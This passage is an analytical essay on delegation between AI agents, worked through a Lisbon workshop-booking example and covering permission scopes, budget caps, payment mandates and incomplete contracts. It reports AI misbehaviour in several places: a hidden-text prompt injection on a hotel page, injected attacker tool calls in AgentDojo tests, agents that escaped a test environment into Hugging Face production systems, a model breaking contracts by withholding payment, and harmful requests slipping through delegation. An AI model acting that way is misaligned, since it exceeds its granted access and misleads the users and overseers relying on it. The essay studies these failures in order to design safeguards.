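| | Previous scope | Subagent's role | Resulting scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Venue listings, email, client files | Venue listings, email, client files, payment system | Venue listings, email, client files |
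| Actions | Search, read file, send email | Search, read file, send email, pay | Search, read file, send email |
| Data | Public, event details, client details | Public, event details, client details | Public, event details, client details |
| Prohibited pairs | Read file and send email | None | Read file and send email |

The subagent's role normally includes payments, but this subagent can't make any because the agent that passed it the task couldn't. It can read a client's file or email a hotel, but not both in one session. This restriction keeps it from emailing confidential client information to the hotel, which checking each permission separately would not prevent. The restriction may also stop the subagent from finishing the job if it has to read the workshop agenda in a client file before it can write to the hotel.

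The agent also has a budget of six ceilings, which can only stay the same or fall along the chain. They limit the depth of delegation, the cumulative potential damage ("blast radius"), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, combinations across domains, and compute cost. Setting the ceiling on irreversible effects to zero would be a sensible way to enforce the Lisbon approval rule, provided the system classifies signing a contract as irreversible.

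Muruaga proves that delegation can't enlarge the set of resources an agent can reach within its damage limit. Suppose the first agent has a limit of 0.8 and has used 0.3, so it can still reach resources rated at 0.5 or less. If the next agent gets a limit of 0.6, it inherits the 0.3 already used and can reach only resources rated at 0.3 or less. The proof would fail if the second agent started from zero.

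To test the design, Muruaga assumed that an attack on the model had already succeeded. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on how well a model resists manipulation. In AgentDojo, a public set of attack tests, the success rate of data theft fell to zero in all four areas of work, from between 75% and 100%. Checking actions against a declared intent cut destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The checks took a fraction of a millisecond, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

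These results against attacks are good, though the system's designer built the test. They are weaker evidence of how the system would handle an honest agent that misunderstands the Lisbon request. The design doesn't validate the individual values in a tool call, and its cost ceiling covers computing, not purchases. A subagent with permission to pay could therefore pay 60,000 euros instead of 6,000 unless another program checked the amount.

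### One price cap and two subagents

A spending limit has to be tracked across all the subagents that share it. Suppose the user has approved a total of 6,000 euros for the workshop, and the events company's agent uses one subagent to book the hall and another to hire the furniture and projector. If the agent copies "at most 6,000 euros" into both handoffs, the user could be billed 12,000 euros even though each subagent stayed within its limit.

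| Method | Hall subagent | Equipment subagent | Most they can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied cap | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Fixed allocations | 4,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| Shared counter | Whatever is left of 6,000 | Whatever is left of 6,000 | 6,000 |

If an agent copies its cap to two subagents, they can together use twice that amount, even if their credentials are narrower. Neither subagent's cap is higher than the delegating agent's, so each chain satisfies the rule that caps can't rise. Muruaga's theorem about blast radius likewise compares agents along a single chain. The total across branches depends on whether they draw on the same running count. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name "aggregation bounds" as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

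An orchestrator can copy prohibitions freely, because if each subagent obeys "don't name the client", the whole group does too. But it has to divide or count anything that adds up, such as money, deposits or the number of hotels to contact.

Fixed allocations are the simplest remedy, because the subagents don't need to communicate. But somebody has to guess the split before knowing the prices. Suppose the cheapest accessible hall costs 4,800 euros and the equipment 900. The total of 5,700 is within the cap, but the hall subagent must turn the hall down because the price is 300 euros over its allocation, even though the equipment subagent has 600 euros left over.

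The events company's agent can move the 600 euros, but it should cut the equipment allocation to 900 before raising the hall allocation to 5,100. If it raises the hall allocation first, the subagents can briefly spend 6,600. It also has to cancel the old hall credential when it issues the new one. Otherwise, a payment system that counts each credential separately might allow 4,500 plus 5,100 euros for halls alone.

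With a shared counter, a program approves each payment:

```
if spent + price <= 6000:
    spent = spent + price
    allow the payment
else:
    refuse the payment
```

The check and the update have to happen as one step. If payments of 4,800 and 1,500 euros arrive together and the program checks both before updating `spent`, it will allow both, for a total of 6,300 euros. Every payment also has to go through the counter, which is easy inside one company and harder when a hotel's agent can charge a card directly.

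The counter would allow the 4,800-euro hall and the 900 euros of equipment without anyone moving money between allocations. The company could also lower the cap by changing one number instead of two credentials. But the counter doesn't reserve money for either purchase. If the equipment subagent acts first and spends 1,500 euros on a better projector, only 4,500 remain, which isn't enough for the hall. A reasonable compromise is to let subagents request temporary reservations and to pay only once all the offers together fit under the cap.

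Dividing the budget can also distort the user's station preference. Suppose the cheapest acceptable hall costs 4,000 euros and the equipment 1,000, or 5,000 in total. If the 10% applies to the total, the workshop may cost 5,500 at a hall near the station, which leaves 4,500 for the hall. A subagent given only hall prices would add 10% to 4,000 and set its limit at 4,400. The agent that has both prices should make this comparison itself.

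### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, has a more developed record of what a user has authorised. Its first version divides the record into three *mandates*:

| Mandate | What it holds | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A description of the desired purchase, an expiry time, and optional limits on merchants, products and refundability | The user, if the agent will buy in the user's absence |
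| Cart | The exact items, the price, the merchant and an expiry time | The merchant, to guarantee the offer, and the user, to approve it |
| Payment | The amount, the payment method and a link to the cart, with a signal to the bank or card network that an agent took part | The user |

The cart mandate suits the Lisbon approval rule. The hotel would sign an offer for a particular hall at 4,800 euros, and the user would approve that offer. A higher price would need a new approval, which A2A's "auth required" state does not specify.

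The intent mandate is weaker. In the first version, its typed fields didn't include a price cap, so "at most 6,000 euros" and "step-free access" belonged in the plain-language description, which a model has to interpret.

A valid signature doesn't show that the user wanted the particular purchase. Suppose the Lisbon user signs an intent mandate and goes on holiday. A hotel's web page contains hidden text that instructs AI agents to treat its hall as fully accessible, and the agent books the hall, which is up a flight of stairs. The user signed the mandate, the hotel signed the offer, and the price is under the cap. Every signature is valid because none covers the agent's judgment that the hall was accessible.

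Signatures are meant to settle who authorised what. They would help the user's bank establish that the hotel had offered this hall and that the user hadn't approved it individually. A user who had to approve the cart could also notice the stairs, if the offer mentioned them. Mandates help less when the agent buys in the user's absence, which is when such a check would be most useful. A signed requirement manifest has the same limit when the agent fills in the facts that a program tests.

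### Permission and objective

A credential limits what an agent may do but doesn't ensure that the agent's actions serve the user's objective. A token that lets the hotel's agent hold a hall for 12 and 13 March also lets it hold an unsuitable one. Muruaga explicitly excludes this problem. The system limits the authority an agent can use but does not address "whether a single authorized action is the right one". Its declaration of intent includes a sentence about the task's objective, but the matching rules apply only to the resources and types of action listed alongside it.

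AGNTCY reaches a similar limit when a person has to approve an agent's request. The approver should see both the original objective and the proposed action, because neither is enough to judge by alone. The resulting permission can restrict the action, the resource and the task, but it can't restrict the agent to "whatever serves the workshop", because a server has no way to check a call against that.

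Giving an agent an objective doesn't give it permission either. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had the legitimate goal of solving a security benchmark. They exploited an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of anything that might help. AGNTCY blames the practice of attaching authority to an agent instead of a task. That is only part of the explanation, because the agents got out through a flaw, not through access somebody had granted them, and narrower credentials would have helped only at systems that checked them.

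For the Lisbon workshop, the hotel's agent therefore needs both the token and the user's sentence about the wheelchairs. The token allows it to hold a hall, but without the sentence it could stay within its permissions and budget and still choose an upstairs hall that wheelchair users might not be able to reach.

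## What typed fields leave out

Suppose the events company finds a second-floor hall in a hotel near the station for 5,200 euros. The hotel has a ramp, a lift and an accessible toilet, so its quote contains `"step_free_access": true` and passes every check. The hotel's website also has a notice that the lift is out of order from 8 to 14 March. An agent that has only the field has little reason to connect the notice with the request, because the field describes the building, which normally qualifies. If the agent also knows that some guests use wheelchairs, it can see that they won't be able to reach the hall on the 12th.

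The two companies could add a field for whether the lift works on the day. That would catch this problem, but not a fire door too heavy to open from a wheelchair, or tables fixed at bar height. The purpose covers all three because an agent can use it to work out requirements that nobody listed.

Knowing the purpose can also reveal that a field is too strict. If the only affordable hall has a single step and the hotel offers a portable ramp, a program that checks only the field will reject the hall. An agent that knows the reason for the rule can ask the user whether the ramp would do. It shouldn't decide this alone, since step-free access is still a hard constraint.

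### Why no list is complete

Economists and lawyers have studied gaps like these in contracts between people for decades. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. It would align the agent perfectly with the person who hires it, but people can rarely write one. Even ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the lift works or a guest cancels, make 1,024 combinations, and the Lisbon user wrote six sentences.

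A contract can also look complete when it isn't. In one of the paper's examples, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't mention a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or a delivery of rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps, and most have a counterpart in the Lisbon case.

| Reason for the gap | Lisbon example |
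|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | The lift breaks down |
| Writing the term costs more effort than it seems worth | The user doesn't list every door and corridor |
| Nobody could verify the term at a reasonable cost | "The staff should be helpful" |
| The parties plan to settle the point when they know more | The user will choose between halls after seeing the quotes |
| The parties expect a third party to settle it | A court could decide whether a hall with a broken lift is "step-free" |
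| One side gains by keeping quiet | The hotel could lose the booking by mentioning the repair |

The paper is about reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour, and not about messages between agents. Its argument still applies, because a task specification is also a finite text that has to cover situations its writer didn't foresee.

### Limits that nobody writes down

People manage to work for each other even if contracts are always incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker with the same contract walks around it, because the contract also has *implied terms*, which come from law and custom. A worker who ignores them can expect to pay for the damage, get a bad reputation or feel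 guilty.

The Lisbon request relies on many implied terms. The agent shouldn't seek a discount by pretending to book for a charity, place holds on ten halls and let nine lapse, or threaten a sales desk with bad reviews. The user would be appalled by any of these but wouldn't think to forbid them.

A longer list of norms wouldn't solve the problem, since norms depend on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the worker should perhaps let the vase break. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict how a community would judge an action in its context. Robots in 2018 were far from being able to do this. Today's language models have learned a lot about lifts, wheelchairs and good manners from human writing, but it is an open question whether they apply it without being told to.

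Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this with 205 simulated phone tasks. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones, with one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent has to switch the sound to mono and centre the balance so that both people hear everything. The best of 16 models met all the requirements in only 48.3% of the tasks, and no model passed more than 48.5% of those about accessibility. When agents failed, they had often not looked for available information, such as a calendar entry or an existing setting.

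The problem is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed, the models date from early 2026 or before, and the agents couldn't ask questions. But an agent that doesn't look around will miss the lift notice too.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent experiment, compared the effects of removing or blurring the goal, the context or the constraints in a request. It tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) on 48 computer tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the results for the full request and two of the six altered versions.

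| Request | Work completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Without a goal, the agents mostly didn't finish, so the user would notice that something was wrong. When the constraints were missing instead, the agents finished as often as before but broke a rule every time they did, so work with a missing constraint can look just as finished as work done properly. This result doesn't prove that agents lack common sense, because a competent person might not have guessed some of the missing rules either, such as a ban on reading a particular profile.

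### The weight of each aim

Fields can also distort an objective by making some parts of it easier to measure than others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result in economics about workers with several tasks. Teachers paid according to test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A school may do better paying a fixed salary, even though test scores are easy to measure.

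In the Lisbon case, suppose two halls pass every check. One costs 4,600 euros, and its sales desk answers questions about access with a standard email. The other costs 4,700, and its manager offers to test the whole route with a wheelchair. If the events company's software ranks halls by price, the first one ranks higher. Most organisers would pay the extra 100 euros for the second, but the quote has no field for the manager's offer.

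The economic result is about people who respond to rewards, whereas a program that sorts quotes by price ignores the manager even without an incentive. The remedy is still similar: the user can keep the 6,000-euro cap as a hard limit, stop ranking by price below it, and ask for a short written comparison of the halls that pass.

### When circumstances change

Contracts between people often include contingency clauses, which set out what happens if a delivery is late or a room becomes unavailable. Agents don't seem to write them unprompted. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), three recent models negotiated catering contracts in prose, with one agent as the customer and another as the supplier. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and none of the contracts had a contingency clause. When prices and deliveries were highly unpredictable,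 many of the contracts left one side worse off than no deal would have. Agents told to include such clauses wrote more of them, but the contracts were little easier to fulfil.

The alternative is to specify in advance who will decide. In the theory, somebody has to have authority over whatever the contract doesn't settle, and it should generally be the party whose decisions on those matters affect the outcome most. For the Lisbon workshop, the events company knows the hotels and can replace one that doesn't answer, but the user should decide whether a portable ramp is acceptable because they know the guests. A short field naming the person to ask about access also covers problems nobody has thought of.

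*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies the same theory to agents that operate a user's online accounts. It argues that the user and the platform can't fully settle in advance what the agent may do, because interfaces, agents' abilities and security holes keep changing.

### Agents that can ask

Renegotiating a contract can take people weeks, while an agent can send a question in a second. If agents always asked when something was unclear, incomplete instructions would matter much less.

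Agents often don't ask, however. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, agents given incomplete requests asked for information or permission in about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. The researchers didn't answer these questions, but estimated how much an answer would have helped by substituting the results of the same model and harness with the full request. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were. An agent knows when it lacks a goal, but has no reason to suspect that a confidentiality rule was left out.

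It also matters when an agent gets the missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied it at fixed points during the agents' work and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents solved 78% when the information came after a tenth of the work, 50% after three-tenths and 39% after seven-tenths, compared with 40% without any clarification. But in code repair, supplying a missing constraint still helped near the end. A late constraint wouldn't help the Lisbon user if an agent had already told a hotel the client's name.

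When the agents could choose whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 sent its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent its first 50% of the way through. These models date from 2025, but Huang and colleagues found low rates with newer models, which suggests that the problem persists.

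Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted this way either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Training seems to help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only relevant questions that the user can answer. In the Lisbon example, the user can answer a question about which station they meant, but not one about the width of the lift door, which only the hotel knows. The trained model matched GPT-5's results on programming tasks while asking 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

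The analogy with human contracts is weaker for penalties. A worker who breaks the vase may lose the next job, but many agents exist for only one task. *Agent Contracts* (2026) concludes that sanctions against such an agent make no sense and relies on budgets and automatic termination instead. The events company, however, continues to exist after the task and can lose customers or face a lawsuit, so it has a reason to make its agent respect implied terms.

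The events company's agent also has interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from an AI system that in principle shares its designer's goal, but this agent works for a different firm from the user's assistant. In a second experiment, Sajja and colleagues had models carry out catering contracts. In 90% of the games, GPT-5.6-Sol, as the customer, broke its agreement with a supplier that was keeping its side, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. It had been told only to maximise its own gain. Violations became much rarer when the researchers told the agents not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again. An orchestrator can't see what instructions the events company has given its agent.

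### The case for prose and the case for fields

*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an open-source framework in which an orchestrator delegates to subagents through a prompt. The paper calls this interface "both the strength and the risk" of delegation. The prompt is flexible and people can read it, but a correct handoff depends on how well the orchestrator writes it, with no typed contract to catch a mistake.

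Prose has practical advantages for stating an objective. It can include the reason for a rule and express doubt, as in "I think they meant Oriente station, but please check". The user can also read it and object. Small errors do less harm in prose. A model will interpret "step-fre access" correctly, but A2A software may ignore a misspelled field altogether. Zhu and colleagues point out that workflows developers lay out in advance can express only the task structures those developers anticipated, and the same is true of a schema.

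An orchestrator that writes in prose may still omit the reasons. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends that every brief for a subagent state the exact question, the permitted sources and actions, the return format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The list is sensible but doesn't include purpose, so an orchestrator could follow it exactly without mentioning the wheelchairs.

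Typed fields are most useful when many people or programs have to use the same information. If six providers each send ten quotes, a program can compare the 60 prices directly when each is in a price field, while reading 60 paragraphs would take an afternoon. A payment system can enforce a maximum charge, but not an instruction like "please be careful with money". An orchestrator may also be more likely to state a task's purpose if there is an empty field for it.

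Prose and typed fields can work together. In the catering experiment, the agents negotiated in prose, and another model then translated the contracts into prices, quantities and schedules that a program could check. A manual review found no errors in the translations. The domain was narrow and the agents had to state the main terms explicitly, so the Lisbon request would be harder to translate.

### Context and failures that stay behind

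A receiving agent may also lack context that the orchestrator had but failed to pass on. In *Lost in Delegation* (November 2026), Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues measured the effect of this on simple factual questions about the publication years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' GDP growth and the launch years of products. Some of the facts were older than the models' training data and some were newer. Four models each answered the questions in four set-ups.

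| Set-up | Who searches the web | Accuracy, older facts | Accuracy, newer facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Nobody | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent | The agent that has the user's question | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | A subagent, if the orchestrator wants one | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | A subagent for each item | 77% | 66% |

Each subagent started with only the orchestrator's prompt and returned only its final answer. Delegation lowered scores by about ten percentage points on newer facts but did little harm on older ones.

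One cause was that orchestrators added details to the question. A user asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, came out. GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name, and the subagent answered 2015, which was right for the song but not for the novel. With forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified whether a title was a book, a film or a song, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones. An orchestrator could cause the same kind of error in Lisbon by telling the hotel's agent "the client is a school" on a hunch.

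Reports back to the orchestrator also left out failures. When a website refused access, a single agent could see the error and try another source. It answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. Different items ran into blocked pages in each set-up, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Missing error reports are still a plausible explanation for the gap, because some orchestrators that weren't told a page was blocked sent the same request again.

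The Lisbon orchestrator could run into this problem if the events company's agent can't open the hotel's notices and reports only that it found no problem with the lift. A2A's principle of opaque execution lets the company keep its agent's full record private, but the agent could still report what it failed to check:

```json
{
  "question": "Does the lift work on 12 and 13 March?",
  "answer": null,
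  "reason": "page_blocked",
  "source": "hotel notices"
}
```

Stojanovska and colleagues tried a simpler version of this by telling subagents to report pages they couldn't open. On recent GDP figures, GPT-5's accuracy under forced delegation rose from 35% to 44%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73% to 64%. The orchestrator also has to use a report well, and instructions alone didn't ensure that. All the models were from 2025, and each worked only with copies of itself, so the effects may differ in size today.

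One purpose of delegation is to keep each agent's context short, so passing on selected information can work better than passing on everything. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that translates physics into computer-checked proofs, subagents have no access to the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator can give them background notes, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. For Lisbon, the equivalent would be a list of the hotels already ruled out and why.

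### Judging the whole from one part

An agent with a narrow subtask may do it perfectly and still contribute to something it should have refused. Suppose one agent is asked to list a workshop's guests, another to find their home addresses, and a third to work out when they will be away. An organiser could have an innocent reason for each request. Together, the three answers would help a burglar, but none of the agents can see that.

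*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's safety alone doesn't reliably carry over to a pair of agents. Most of the models tested were more likely to carry out harmful requests when one agent delegated to another, though some were less likely to. The receiving agent saw only its own instruction, and the delegating agent had sometimes removed the part that revealed the intent. Safeguards on only one of the agents weren't a dependable fix.

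This supports telling the receiving agent what the work is for, but only up to a point. A dishonest delegating agent can invent a purpose, and a plausible one may make the receiving agent more likely to accept a harmful subtask. Someone who can see all the subtasks, such as the company that runs the orchestrator, has to judge them together.

### Reasons to withhold the purpose

Users also have good reasons not to tell every agent everything. "Some of the guests use wheelchairs" is information about people's health, and at a small workshop a hotel might be able to identify them. Disclosing the purpose can also weaken the user's bargaining position. If only two halls in Lisbon are suitable, a hotel that knows how badly the user needs one can charge more.

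Agents aren't good at deciding what to leave out, either. In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's examples, a user asks an agent to forward a project's emails to a new supplier. The user expects the agent to remove internal comments about pricing first but doesn't say so. The best model passed 47.8% of the scenarios about privacy and security.

The choice isn't simply between the whole purpose and none of it. The orchestrator can pass on as much as the other agent needs:

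| What the hotel's agent receives | What it can notice | What it learns about the guests |
|---|---|---|
| `"step_free_access": true` | A building with no ramp or lift | Almost nothing |
| "Everyone must be able to reach the hall and a toilet without stairs on both days." | The broken lift | Little more |
| "Some of the guests use wheelchairs." | The lift, the heavy door and the high tables | That some of them have a disability |
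| Names and medical details | Perhaps a need specific to one guest | Far more than it needs to find a hall |

The second version is enough for a hotel's agent that only answers questions about its own building. The events company's agent has to recognise problems that nobody listed when it chooses between halls, so it should have the third version, but neither agent needs the names.

The orchestrator can also withhold the purpose and ask a broader question: "What will be closed, broken or under repair in the hotel on 12 and 13 March?" The question reveals nothing about the guests, and the orchestrator can judge the answer because it has the information about the wheelchairs. But the information about the lift then has to pass through two handoffs on the way back, and in the bank experiment some models lost most of the facts that had to pass through two handoffs.
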